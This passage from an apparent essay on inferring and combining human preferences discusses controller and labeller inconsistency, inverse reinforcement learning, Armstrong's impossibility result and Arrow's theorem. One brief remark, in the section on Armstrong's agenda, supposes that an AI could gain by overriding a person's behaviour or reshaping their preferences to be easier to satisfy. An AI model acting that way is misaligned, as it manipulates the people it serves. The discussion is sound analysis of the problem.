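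A second group, nine Swedish trainees, tried two versions of the display. They accepted 14 of 18 advisories that matched their own style and 12 of 18 that matched a colleague's, too small a difference to support any conclusion. Neither display led to more acceptances. The trainees tended to change aircraft speeds more often when the display showed the safe speeds directly, but three of them accounted for most of this difference. Westin warns that advice tailored to a controller using one display may not suit the same controller using another. Redesigning the display may therefore change the choices an assistant learns from.

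### The same conflict four times

*Air Traffic Controller Decision-Making Consistency and Consensus in Conflict Solution Performance* (Westin, Hilburn and Borst, 2015) measured how consistently the same 14 Swedish participants solved one conflict by hand, without any advice. Two identical aircraft approached a crossing point at right angles, at the same speed and from the same distance, so the geometry favoured neither. Each participant met this conflict four times, in mirrored versions, among six runs of other scenes.

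The researchers called a participant consistent if at least three of the four solutions matched. But two solutions can match in one respect and differ in another. For example, a controller who turns aircraft A behind B one time and B behind A the next has moved a different aircraft each time, but has sent it behind the other both times. The table gives the results for four descriptions of the solution, and the number of participants who would count as consistent if they had picked an aircraft and a direction by tossing coins.

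| What had to match | Consistent participants, out of 14 | Expected from coin tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Which aircraft the participant moved first | 6 | about 9 |
| Left or right turn | 8 | about 9 |
| Passing in front of the other aircraft or behind it | 11 | about 9 |
| Aircraft, type of manoeuvre and direction together | 3 | about 3 |

Every participant was consistent on at least one description, and the researchers concluded that controllers have individual styles. This consistency is weak evidence for that, because about nine in ten people who chose by tossing coins would also count as consistent on at least one description. Someone who tossed one coin for the aircraft and another for the direction would fail all of the first three descriptions only if the four runs produced each of the four combinations exactly once, which has a 24 in 256 chance. Westin and colleagues point out that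 it is difficult to set a threshold when a description has only two options.

Counting only the participants who made the same choice all four times is stricter and gives better evidence. Six participants always passed on the same side, whereas about two would have done so if everyone had chosen by coin toss. These six seem to have had real habits, but they conflicted with each other, since four always passed behind and two always passed in front.

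Some of the participants' reasons also conflicted. One said that going behind another aircraft feels safer and makes it easier to adjust the heading later. Others preferred to turn both aircraft a little, and one wrote that this would "divide the delay across the two a/c". Wanting a margin for error and wanting to treat two flights fairly are different aims, and observing these controllers further would not remove that difference.

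Participants' stated preferences did not always match their actions. When they were shown a picture of the conflict afterwards, four said they would send one particular aircraft behind the other, and nobody explicitly suggested the reverse. But one version of the reverse had been among the most common solutions in the simulator, making up 34% of the total. An assistant that relied on the interviews would have learned a different preference from one that relied on the simulator log.

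Participants also varied in when they acted. Eight first intervened within the same 15-second window in all four runs, while the other six spread their interventions over 22 to 35 seconds. The available solutions change as the aircraft converge, so a controller who acts later may choose differently because the problem has changed.

Westin also analysed 255 manual solutions from the Shannon controllers. The geometry of each of these conflicts did favour a particular solution, but the controllers still produced between 19 and 32 different solutions per scene. Westin concludes that controllers were consistent in their broad strategy, such as whether to pass in front or behind, but inconsistent in details such as the direction and exact angle of a turn. Most agreed on which aircraft should go in front when the geometry favoured one of them.

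This helps explain the rejected advisories. A controller may care about keeping one aircraft behind another but have no settled view on how to do it. Replaying an old solution then repeats details that never reflected a preference. Westin and colleagues also suggest that the original experiment may have used the wrong definition of a controller's style. Anyone fitting a utility function to control-room logs faces the same problem. If the function assigns values to exact settings when Anna cares only about the resulting state of the grid, it will represent arbitrary variation as preference.

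### When advice suits one person but not the group

MAHALO, a successor to MUFASA, tried to separate individual preferences from shared ones. *Learning for Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023) describes trials with 36 controllers in two EU countries. The researchers recorded how the controllers worked and trained machine-learning models on the recordings. They then gave each controller advice based on that controller's own behaviour, the group's average behaviour, or what the system calculated to be optimal.

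Air traffic controllers responded more favourably to advice that kept aircraft about as far apart as the controllers themselves preferred. This suggests that a controller's preferred distance is steady enough to measure in one session and use in another. Other preferences were less general, and only some controllers cared which aircraft the advice moved. Advice based on the group's average preferences did not increase acceptance or agreement.

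Averaging controllers' preferences can produce a result that suits none of them, such as a gap of eight miles when half prefer six and half prefer ten. If half prefer to send one aircraft in front of another and half prefer to send it behind, the midpoint is a collision course. Still, Cocchioni and colleagues warn that copying individual controllers could make the system perform worse. They recommend looking for the best solution first, then adjusting it to the individual where appropriate. Favourable responses show what controllers like, which may differ from what is safe or efficient.

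People also differ in work where no one's safety is at stake. In *Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, Erarslan, Sevilla Salcedo and colleagues (2025) worked with three operators of a machine that turns plant protein into a meat substitute. Each operator wanted the best texture and could adjust the temperature, water feed and screw speed. They compared each sample with the one before it and said which was better, or that the two were the same. An algorithm used these answers to estimate each operator's utility function and suggest settings to try next.

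After 30 samples with each of the three operators, the algorithm had found a different optimum for each. One operator preferred balanced settings, another found two distinct settings acceptable, and the third strongly favoured a high water content within a particular temperature range. All three were satisfied with the result. Each then tried one to four times to beat it by hand, and none preferred the new samples.

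Each of the three operators went through the process only once, so their different optima do not establish that they had different utility functions. The algorithm might have found a different optimum if the same operator had repeated the process. The operators also ranged from novice to expert, so part of the difference may reflect skill in judging samples. And since there may be many good settings, the operators might have accepted each other's products.

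The operators answered "the same" two to four times each. Their instructions were to give this answer both when the samples seemed equally good and when they could not tell the difference. Erarslan and colleagues note that an operator often can't choose between samples that are bad in different ways. The operator may be unable to compare such samples, as with the law and orchestra jobs, but the answer is recorded the same way as indifference.

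### People who label AI outputs

Developers train language models partly on the choices of labellers, who typically read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. In *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, a lecture from a course on these training methods, Lambert argues that such choices do not behave like fixed preferences. Labellers' preferences drift during the work and afterwards, and they depend on how the question is framed. A labeller also has to compress helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and much else into a single judgement. Lambert does not measure the size of these effects. Outsiders can rarely measure it either, because very few open models come with their human preference data and an account of how the developers collected it.

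How a question is asked affects how much inconsistency appears. An early interface for Anthropic's Claude models used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so labellers had to favour one answer even if they saw no difference. When two answers are nearly identical, this records indifference as a preference, which the same labeller may well reverse the next day. The public comparison site Chatbot Arena lets people declare a tie instead.

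Developers often measure how often two labellers agree, but this rate doesn't distinguish mistakes from differences in preference. Suppose all labellers have the same preferences and each picks the wrong one of two answers 20% of the time, at random. Two labellers agree when both are right (0.8 × 0.8 = 64%) or both are wrong (0.2 × 0.2 = 4%), so they agree 68% of the time. Now suppose nobody makes mistakes, but on each question 80% of labellers prefer one answer and 20% prefer the other. Two randomly chosen labellers would also agree 68% of the time.

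Asking the same labeller twice shows whether labellers disagree with each other because they make random errors or because they have different preferences. The labellers who make random errors would agree with their own earlier choices 68% of the time, while those who never make mistakes would always agree with them. Interpreting either self-agreement or agreement between labellers therefore requires both figures. Even perfect self-agreement doesn't show that a labeller is judging quality, because a labeller who always picks the longer response without reading it will also be perfectly consistent.

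Labels can change for organisational reasons too. Lambert describes a typical contract for human preference data, worth about $500,000, in which the buyer throws out much of the first batches while settling on goals and methods. Answers from before and after such a change may conflict because the labellers received different instructions. Lambert also asks whether labellers follow their instructions or their own values, and whether disagreement between them is noise or signal. When labellers split, a developer can go with the majority if the minority made mistakes, but doing so overrides the minority if they wanted something else.

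### Noise, bias, change and conflict

Inconsistent choices have at least four possible causes, and a remedy for one can make another worse.

| Cause | Typical pattern | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Answers reverse at random, mostly between options of similar value | Ask more often and average the answers |
| Bias | Answers shift with something that should not matter, such as a label | Vary or remove it, or correct for its effect |
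| Changed preferences | Early answers agree with each other and so do late ones, but the two groups differ | Ask again and give old answers less weight |
| Real conflict | Each person answers steadily, but people differ | Decide how to weigh the competing views |

Averaging reduces noise because random errors tend to cancel out. It doesn't remove a bias that pushes every answer the same way, and more data only makes the wrong answer look more certain. If Anna's preferences have changed, an average mixes her past and present views. If she and Carla really disagree, averaging resolves their disagreement without their knowledge.

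Sorting a case into one of these rows takes judgement as well as data. Whether a label "should not matter" is debatable, since a controller who trusts a colleague's advice more than a machine's may have more experience of colleagues. A change over time may reflect improved skill, which an assistant should follow, or fatigue, which it should ignore. One person's goals can also conflict, as when a controller wants both to keep a safe margin and to share the delay fairly.

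The Shannon experiment could not separate these causes, but a larger version might. The researchers could offer each controller the same replay twice within a session and again a month later, attributing it sometimes to a colleague and sometimes to a machine. Random reversals within a session would point to noise, and a difference between the two labels would point to bias. Controllers who answered consistently within each session but differently a month later would probably have changed their preferences. If two controllers gave opposite answers under both labels and in every session, an assistant that had to advise both would need a reason to side with one.

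## Inferring a utility function from one person's choices

Suppose Anna's choices are consistent enough to come from a single utility function. An assistant still has to infer that function from the control-room log, which records only what she did. The standard method is inverse reinforcement learning, which has two limits that more data of the same kind would not remove. Many reward functions fit the behaviour of even a perfect chooser, and if the chooser makes mistakes, the inferred function depends on what the assistant assumes about those mistakes.

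### From a log to a reward function

In an essay for the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans describe a version of the method based on probabilities. Applied to Anna, it has four steps:

1. **Collect the data.** These are pairs of situations and actions, such as an overload on a particular line at 6 p.m. and Anna's decision to switch a substation.
2. **Describe the environment.** The assistant needs to know which actions were available and how likely each was to lead to each new situation. Mussi, Losapio and colleagues (2024), in *AI for the operation of critical energy and mobility network infrastructures*, describe power grids, railways and air traffic in this form and list a simulator for each.
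3. **Assume a choice model.** The simplest is that Anna always takes the best action. Most researchers instead assume that she usually does, and that the probability of her taking action *a* is P(a) = exp(βu(a)) / Σ exp(βu(b)). Here u(a) is the total reward she can expect after *a*, and the sum covers every available action *b*. If β is 0 she chooses at random, and the larger β is, the more reliably she takes the best action. (This β is unrelated to the discount factor, whose usual symbol in this field is γ.)
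4. **Fit the reward.** The assistant searches for reward functions that make the recorded choices likely.

The fourth step has several versions. Rawat and Rust explain that Ng and Russell's original algorithms searched for the reward function under which the expert's behaviour beat every alternative by the widest margin. According to *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025), a standard approach in both machine learning and economics is to pick the reward function that makes the recorded actions most probable under the formula above. Steinhardt and Evans start with a probability for each candidate function and update it as the data come in.

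Suppose the assistant knows that Anna has either her own utilities from the first table or Bram's, and considers both equally likely. Suppose also that she chooses only between switching and redispatch, with β = 0.1. With her own utilities, switching is better by 5.9, so she would switch 64% of the time. With Bram's, redispatch is better by about 1, so she would switch 47% of the time. If she switches on 14 of 20 evenings, that record is about seven times as likely with her own utilities as with Bram's, and the probability that she has her own rises from 50% to 87%. If the choice model allowed no errors, neither function could produce this record, because each makes the same option best every evening.

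The result is a reward function, or a set of reward functions each with a probability, that the assistant can use to plan. Ng and Russell preferred inferring a reward function to copying the expert's policy because a reward function is usually a much shorter description of the behaviour. It may also still apply when the environment changes.

Researchers often shorten the description further by treating the reward as a weighted sum of a few quantities. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) inferred the weights that simulated agents gave to different values when fighting fires and when choosing routes on a road network based on Shanghai's. The weights were harder to learn in the road example because the values were correlated. Anna's log would have the same problem if the cheapest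 remedy were always the fastest, because her choices would not show whether she cared about price or speed.

### A perfect chooser leaves many rewards possible

Suppose Anna never makes a mistake. A reward function that gives zero to everything fits her behaviour, since it makes every action equally good and therefore optimal. An assistant that settled on this function could explain every choice in her log but would have learned nothing about what she wants.

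Other functions that fit look more informative. Take any reward function R, give each situation *s* an arbitrary number Φ(s), called its potential, and define

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where *s* is the situation before a step and *s′* the situation after it. This is called potential shaping. For example, let γ be 0.99, and let Φ be 50 when a substation has its usual layout and 0 when it does not. Shaping then adds the following rewards:

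| What happens during the step | Added reward |
|---|---|
| The usual layout stays in place | −0.5 |
| Anna changes the usual layout | −50 |
| The changed layout stays in place | 0 |
| Anna restores the usual layout | +49.5 |

Anna would behave identically under R and R′, even though R′ seems to show that she hates changing the layout and loves restoring it. If she starts with the usual layout, the added rewards have a discounted total of −50 whatever she does. Leaving the substation alone adds −0.5 at every step, which comes to −0.5 / (1 − 0.99) = −50. Changing the layout at once and keeping it that way adds −50 immediately and nothing after that. In general, each step adds a potential that the next step subtracts, so only −Φ of the starting situation remains.

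*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows how much different kinds of data can reveal about a utility function. The table gives some of its results for an assistant that has unlimited data, a correct model of how the person chooses, and full knowledge of the environment.

| Data | What stays unknown about the reward |
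|---|---|
| Actions of a perfect chooser | Almost everything except which actions are best in the situations the person visits |
| Actions under the noisy-choice formula | Potential shaping, and how the average reward for an action divides among its possible results |
| Noisy comparisons between any two possible sequences of events | Only the rewards for events that cannot happen |
| Error-free comparisons between the same sequences | At least the scale, and in some environments everything but the order of the rewards and which of them are zero |

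The assistant can learn more from noisy comparisons than from error-free ones. If Anna always picks the sequence she prefers, the assistant learns her ranking but not how strong her preferences are. If her errors follow the formula, she makes more of them when two sequences are close in value, so the assistant can infer how close they are from how often she errs. This inference depends on the formula describing her errors correctly.

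The ambiguity is often harmless. If a perfect chooser sometimes takes each of several equally good actions, the all-zero function no longer fits, because under it Anna would sometimes take every available action. The functions that do fit all rank the same actions as best in that environment, though they may differ wildly in other respects. An assistant that only has to run the same grid under the same conditions could use any of them.

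Utilities that fit a person's choices in one situation can lead an assistant to make harmful choices when conditions change. In the original overload, switching carried a 5% risk of a blackout and redispatch a 1% risk. Consider a second set of utilities for Anna: 95 for a safe line, 89 for a safe line with compensation to pay, 70 if the factory loses half a shift and 95 for a blackout. A person with these utilities would not mind a blackout. But switching still has an expected utility of 95, redispatch about 89.1 and curtailment 70, as they do under her real utilities, so nothing Anna does in this situation can distinguish the two sets. If a storm then raises the blackout risk from switching to 30%, the expected utility of switching falls to 70 under her real utilities but stays at 95 under the second set. An assistant using the second set would keep switching.

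Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that some functions that fit the old data will fail after any change in how the environment works, however small, if the reward for a step may depend on where the step leads. A change in the discount factor can have the same effect. These are worst-case results, and a learning algorithm might not pick one of the functions that fail.

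### Watching the same person in several environments

The storm also suggests a remedy, because the assistant will learn that Anna minds blackouts if it sees her handle some overloads with a 5% risk and others with a 30% risk. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that as few as two sufficiently different environments can resolve this kind of ambiguity. Rawat and Rust cite a 2022 proof that the inferred reward can carry over to a new environment even when the data do not identify it fully.

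An expert's time is expensive, so Villin and colleagues designed an algorithm to choose which environments to show the expert. It first cycles through all of them to get a rough estimate of the reward, then picks whichever environment would reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. They tested it with a simulated expert in sets of 100 random mazes. A version that skipped the initial cycle learned as much from 20 demonstrations as simply cycling through the mazes did from 100.

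The algorithm often chose mazes in which the expert could not reach any goal. The expert then wandered at random, which showed that no ordinary square was worth more than another. In a separate test on 1,000 new environments, the same version's worst-case loss was about a third lower than that of cycling and about half that of learning from one fixed environment.

A control-room simulator could use the same idea by replaying one overload with different risks and prices. But Villin and colleagues also prove that if a new environment depends on a part of the reward that did not matter in any earlier one, some error may remain no matter how many more demonstrations the expert gives in the earlier environments. If nothing ever went badly wrong in the simulator, Anna's choices would not reveal her attitude to disasters. The experts in Villin and colleagues' work were also programs that followed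 the noisy-choice formula with a β the algorithm knew. If an expert departs from the assumed model, the guarantees include an extra error proportional to the expert's shortfall.

### Three readings of the same behaviour

More environments help only if the assistant knows how Anna turns what she wants into what she does. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer could infer without knowing this. They assumed that the observer can already predict the person's action in every situation. The observer then has to split the behaviour into a reward function and a "planner", the process that turns the reward function into actions. Anna's behaviour has at least three such explanations:

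- **She is rational and her reward function is R.** She wants safe lines at low cost and acts accordingly.
- **She is anti-rational and her reward function is −R.** She wants overloads and waste, and always takes the action that serves those wants worst.
- **She is indifferent and her reward is always zero.** She follows fixed habits that happen to keep the lines safe, and doesn't care about the result.

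All three predict the same actions in every environment, so we can't tell which is right by observing Anna further. Any reward function fits her behaviour if we choose a suitable planner. Without an assumption about the planner, an assistant has no safe policy. Whatever it does, some reward function that fits her behaviour makes the loss at least half the largest loss possible.

Preferring the simplest explanation of a person's choices does little to separate the rational explanation from the anti-rational one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces its planner and reward function. Inserting two minus signs turns the rational explanation into the anti-rational one, so the two programs are almost equally long.

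The indifferent explanation does even better. No explanation that reproduces Anna's behaviour can be much shorter than the shortest program that generates it, and the indifferent explanation is just that program and a zero. A realistic account would also have to specify where Anna's judgement goes wrong and by how much, which takes more information because people's biases are intricate. For instance, an irrelevant number can affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Choosing the shortest program would therefore probably favour an explanation that gives the assistant no information about what Anna wants.

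Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the useless explanations are short, provided the programming language can express simple operations briefly. They conjecture that the realistic explanation is longer, and support this with evidence that judgements of what is rational vary between cultures, between people and even within one person. Someone could design a language in which the realistic explanation is the shortest, but only if they already knew that explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that counting a program's running time, or requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex, would not solve the problem.

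We rule out the possibility that Anna wants blackouts because we assume that people mostly try to get what they want, but we did not learn that assumption from her log. Armstrong and Mindermann call it a normative assumption and conclude that designers have to build some normative assumptions into any system that infers preferences. This one makes extreme explanations easy to exclude, but ordinary cases are harder. If Anna skips a precaution at 4 a.m., she may think it unnecessary or she may be tired, and both explanations are consistent with the assumption.

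Knowing how a person reaches a decision can help an observer infer what the person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with a strong hand who matches her opponent's bet. If she wants money, she may have estimated from the cards that her chance of winning was above half. If she wants to flatter her opponent by losing to him, she may have judged from his confidence that her chance was below half. Her action is the same in both cases, but her reasoning would show which goal she had. An observer who could see that reasoning would still need to know which part of it represented her chance of winning, and the parts of a human brain are not labeled.

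### Strong preferences or few mistakes

The noisy-choice formula is the most common normative assumption. It treats errors as random and makes them rarer when more is at stake. For two options it becomes

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(u(A) − u(B)))).

Suppose Anna chooses switching over redispatch on 76% of similar evenings. The odds are 0.76 to 0.24, or about 3.17 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 3.17 is 1.15. So β times the gap in utility must equal 1.15. The gap could be 1.15 with β = 1, or 0.5 with β = 2.3. In the second case Anna cares less about the difference but makes fewer mistakes for a gap of any given size. Both versions predict 76%, so observing more of these evenings would not help to choose between them.

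Assuming the wrong β does little harm if the true β is the same in every situation. Assuming twice the true β, for example, halves every inferred gap in utility, which only changes the scale. Skalse and Abate prove that a wrong β is the only error in the noisy-choice model that still lets the inferred reward rank all policies correctly. If the reward only has to identify the best actions, the person's mistakes can also follow other patterns, as long as the best action is always the most likely one.

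But β may vary. Suppose the true gap is always 1.15, but tiredness lowers Anna's β from 1 during the day to 0.5 at night. She will choose switching 76% of the time during the day and 64% at night. An assistant that assumes β is always 1 will infer that the gap shrinks to about 0.58 at night, and that she then cares only half as much about which remedy it uses.

### What a wrong choice model does to the reward

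Wrong assumptions about a person's beliefs can also distort the inferred reward. Suppose Anna thinks switching carries a 15% risk of a blackout, when the real risk is 5%. By her own utilities, switching is then worth 85 and redispatch 89.1, so she always redispatches. An assistant that assumes she knows the real risk will value switching at 95. To make redispatch at least as good, it has to raise the utility of paying the generator from 90 to about 96. It will conclude that the compensation bothers her less than half as much as it really does, and may then spend money she would have saved.

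Steinhardt and Evans give two everyday examples of the same problem. A person walks to a café that has closed. If we assume the person knew it was closed, we have to infer a different goal, such as going for a walk. Similarly, if we assume people never forget their passwords, someone who often resets them might appear to enjoy doing so.

The record may also lack something that the person saw. A doctor might change a treatment because of how the patient looks, for example, while the database contains only test results. Standard methods can then infer misleading rewards, as Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm estimates how much information could be missing from a set of records. They tested it on simulated navigation tasks, a cancer-treatment simulator and data from intensive care.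 The estimate can give an analyst reason to distrust the inferred reward, but it can't recover what the doctor saw.

A choice model can make accurate predictions and still be wrong. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model that includes the goal but gets some details of the plan wrong could easily score lower. An algorithm that maximises accuracy would then choose the wrong reward function, and an assistant using that function would find additional boring tasks for the person to do.

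Skalse and Abate show that if the standard models contain even a small error about the environment or the discount factor, they cannot guarantee that the inferred reward will lead to the right actions. This result does not establish how often the inferred reward leads to wrong actions in practice. They cite a 2021 study by Chan and colleagues, who found that wrong choice models could cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrank as the models became more accurate. This suggests that improving the choice model is worthwhile even if it never becomes perfect.

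### Building known biases into the model

One way to improve the choice model is to include biases that psychologists have already described, such as hyperbolic discounting. Many people mind an unpleasant task today far more than the same task tomorrow, but hardly distinguish between doing it in 30 days and doing it in 31. A person who discounts the future this way can procrastinate by planning every day to start work tomorrow.

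Steinhardt and Evans simulated inference about a person who has nine days to write a paper. The work costs 1 unit, and finishing brings an unknown reward that shrinks slightly with each day of delay. A rational person would write the paper on the first day or not at all, but this person waits until the last day. The researchers compared two choice models:

- **Random errors only.** After six days of waiting, this model gave high confidence that the reward was below 1, meaning that the person did not care about the paper. When the person finished it after all, the estimate returned to roughly where it had started, because the model could explain the whole sequence only as extreme randomness.
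- **Random errors and possible hyperbolic discounting.** This model estimated the strength of the bias together with the reward, and never gave high confidence that the person did not care.

Evans and colleagues had already used this approach, including in a 2016 paper. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, Evans's group inferred people's preferences and specific biases, such as short-sighted planning, at the same time. The approach partly answers Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, because a list of permitted biases is itself a normative assumption and excludes the anti-rational and indifferent explanations. But it works only for biases on the list, and someone has to decide which patterns count as biases, since a person who waits until the last day might just work better under pressure.

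Modelling attitudes to risk requires a different extension. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, consider a choice between a certain €50 and a gamble that pays €150 or nothing. They expect most people to take the €50 if they have won nothing so far, but to gamble if they have already won €1,000. A standard model omits past winnings from its description of the situation, so the two choices appear to conflict.

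Lazzati and Metelli add a second function that describes how much the person values each possible total reward, and they infer it from behaviour when the rewards are known. As with the reward function, several versions usually fit the same behaviour, and some of them make wrong predictions in new environments. Observing the person in more environments rules out some of these versions.

The assistant could also learn the choice model from data instead of relying on a list. According to Skalse and Abate, Shah and colleagues tried learning the choice model and the reward in separate steps in a 2019 study and met significant practical difficulties. Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that a preference for simplicity alone is not enough to learn both at once from a single record.

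### People who are still learning

All these models assume that a person's behaviour has a fixed relationship to the reward. But a new operator who tries curtailment twice in the first month and never again may just have been finding out what it involves. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) analyses this case for an observer who sees a learner's choices but not the learner's rewards. What the observer can infer depends on how the person learns.

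The first assumption is only that the learner's average loss, compared with always taking the best action, shrinks towards zero. The observer can then predict the best action well by copying the learner's latest choice. In general, the observer can't infer anything more, such as how much the learner values each action. A learner who takes action 1 every time might value it at 1 and every other action at 0, or might value all the actions equally. Both possibilities fit the choices perfectly, and no estimate can be close to both.

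The observer can learn more if the person follows the noisy-choice formula, using estimates of the reward that become accurate over time. If p(a) is the share of occasions on which the person has taken action *a*, the observer can estimate

u(a) = (1/β) × (ln p(a) − the average of ln p over all actions).

The average utility is set to zero because choices reveal only differences in utility. If a new operator has chosen switching 60% of the time, redispatch 30% and curtailment 10%, then with β = 1 the estimated utilities are about 0.83, 0.14 and −0.96. The operator's early experiments distort these estimates, but their influence fades. If the learner's total error grows no faster than the square root of the number of choices, the observer's average error also falls towards zero.

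This result holds only if the person has tried every action at least once and the observer knows β. The guarantee is weak for actions that the person rarely takes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that the formula is not a realistic account of people's limited abilities, since following it exactly would require perfect knowledge of what each action is worth. They also assume that the true reward stays fixed while the person learns about it. An operator whose priorities change with experience would not fit the model, although the log might look similar.

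### Building an adequate function from partial preferences

Stuart Armstrong responded to his impossibility result by looking for preferences in people's minds instead of their behaviour, a research agenda he explained in the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019). The agenda starts from "partial preferences", which are judgements people make within small mental models. Someone who wants to take a friend to a film pictures the film, themselves and the friend, and ignores almost everything else. Armstrong's normative assumption is that people prefer what they privately model as better, even if they say or do something different.

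The first part of the agenda is to identify these mental models, and the second is to combine the partial preferences into one utility function. Armstrong considers the first part more important, because it determines what there is to combine. It is also difficult, because an assistant can't read Anna's mental models from the log, and if it asks her, she may describe models she doesn't use, just as air traffic controllers described solutions they did not use in the simulator.

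Armstrong says human values are contradictory, changeable, manipulable and underdefined, but he regards only their being underdefined as really difficult. His example is an elected leader who starts to behave like a dictator. People have views about resisting tyranny and about respecting elections, but they may never have considered a case that involves both, so they have no preference about it yet. He therefore advises against steering towards futures in which our moral categories stop working.

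He may be too optimistic about manipulation. He and Mindermann point out in their paper that an AI trying to satisfy an imperfectly rational person could gain by overriding that person's behaviour or giving them preferences that are easier to satisfy.

Armstrong wants a utility function mainly for stability. He argues that agents without one lose value and come under pressure to become consistent, so their goals may drift in ways nobody controls. The money-pump arguments support this for preference cycles, but much less for options a person can't compare, where the synthesis would supply a preference the person never had.

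He also rejects asking people to refine their preferences until they are fully consistent. Very simple preferences are the easiest to make consistent, so he fears this process would throw away much of what people value. He aims for an "adequate" function that keeps as many of the original preferences as possible.

Armstrong provides default rules so that the process always produces an answer. One rule adds together people's preferences about the world, and he expects this to remove most contradictions because few of these preferences are exact opposites. Preferences about one's own identity, such as wanting to believe only the truth, are more fragile, so another rule combines them while avoiding a large loss on any one. People's preferences about their own preferences can override these defaults.

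The choice of default rules can change the result. Suppose Anna prefers switching to redispatch with a strength of 4, redispatch to curtailment with a strength of 2, and curtailment to switching with a strength of 1. One simple rule scores each remedy by adding the strengths in its favour and subtracting the strengths against it. Switching scores 4 − 1 = 3, curtailment 1 − 2 = −1 and redispatch 2 − 4 = −2. Another reasonable rule drops the weakest preference in the cycle, which leaves switching first, redispatch second and curtailment last. Both rules rank switching first, but if the substation is out of service, an assistant using the first rule will cut the factory's power, and one using the second will pay the generator.

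## Combining the preferences of people who disagree

Even with exact, unchanging rankings of the three remedies from Anna, Bram and Carla, an assistant would still need a single ranking to act on. The obvious way to get one is to take a majority vote on each pair of remedies.

### When majorities form a cycle

On one particular evening, the operators rank the remedies like this:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
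|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | switching | redispatch | curtailment |
| Bram | redispatch | curtailment | switching |
| Carla | curtailment | switching | redispatch |

Anna and Carla prefer switching to redispatch, Anna and Bram prefer redispatch to curtailment, and Bram and Carla prefer curtailment to switching. Each majority is two to one, and the three majority preferences form a cycle. A utility function for the group would have to satisfy u(switching) > u(redispatch) > u(curtailment) > u(switching), which is impossible because no number is greater than itself.

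In an earlier example, Anna held all three of these rankings, one each for calm, windy and frosty evenings. The assistant could check the weather and use that evening's ranking, but here all three apply at once.

The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785. One consequence is that whoever programs the order of voting chooses the remedy. The remedy left out of the first vote always wins. For example, if the assistant compares switching with redispatch and then compares the winner with curtailment, curtailment wins.

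Three people can rank three options without ties in 216 combinations, and 12 of these (about 6%) produce a cycle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, cycles become more common with more people and more options if every combination is equally likely, but even small systematic departures from equal likelihood can make them much rarer. Such departures are probably present among operators with the same training. But an assistant that compares hundreds of switching plans has many more opportunities to encounter a cycle than one that compares three remedies.

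### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow, then a graduate student, asked whether any other method of combining rankings would do better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives his conditions in their modern form:

- **Unrestricted domain:** the method must work whatever the operators' rankings turn out to be. With three operators, three remedies and ties allowed, there are 2,197 combinations.
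- **Social ordering:** the result must be a complete and transitive ranking, possibly with ties.
- **Weak Pareto:** if everyone strictly prefers switching to redispatch, the group ranking must put switching higher.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the group's ranking of switching and redispatch may depend only on how each operator ranks those two. Moving curtailment up or down somebody's list must not affect it.
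- **Non-dictatorship:** there must be no operator whose strict preferences always become the group's, whatever the others want.

Arrow proved that with more than two options, no method satisfies all five conditions. Majority voting works well when there are only two options.

The cycle above helps to explain the conflict. Imagine a method that always follows Anna and Bram when they agree. Both prefer redispatch to curtailment, so the group ranking puts redispatch above curtailment. The method then has to place switching somewhere:

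- If it puts switching above curtailment, it sides with Anna against Bram and Carla, who both prefer curtailment.
- If it does not, then switching must rank below redispatch, and the method sides with Bram against Anna and Carla, who both prefer switching.

Either way, one operator prevails over both of the others on one comparison. By independence, the same operator must prevail whenever the three split the same way on those two remedies, whatever they think of the third. A few more steps like this extend the operator's power to every pair of remedies, which makes that operator a dictator.

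A method that does not always follow Anna and Bram has the same problem. The Pareto condition requires it to follow all three operators when they agree. If we divide the three into one operator and a pair, a similar argument shows that the method must always follow either that operator or the pair. With more people, repeating the argument shrinks the group that the method must always follow until only one person is left.

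We can escape the theorem only by giving up one of its conditions. Allowing indifference to be intransitive helps little, because Allan Gibbard showed that the remaining methods give each member of some group, possibly everyone, a veto over any strict preference they oppose. If all three operators had a veto, all three remedies would be tied on the evening of the cycle.

Independence is easier to give up. Most familiar voting methods for three or more options violate it, including Borda counting, which awards points for each position in a ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people have said little in its defence. If Anna ranks nine other plans between switching and redispatch, that is some evidence that she strongly prefers switching, but under independence the assistant can't use it. Without independence, though, adding a plan that nobody would choose can change which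 of the other plans the assistant recommends.

### Operators who know that their answers count

Arrow's theorem assumes that people report their rankings honestly. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a theorem about rules that accept all possible rankings, always pick one winner and can pick at least three different options. Unless such a rule is a dictatorship, there is some situation in which a person gets a better result by submitting a false ranking.

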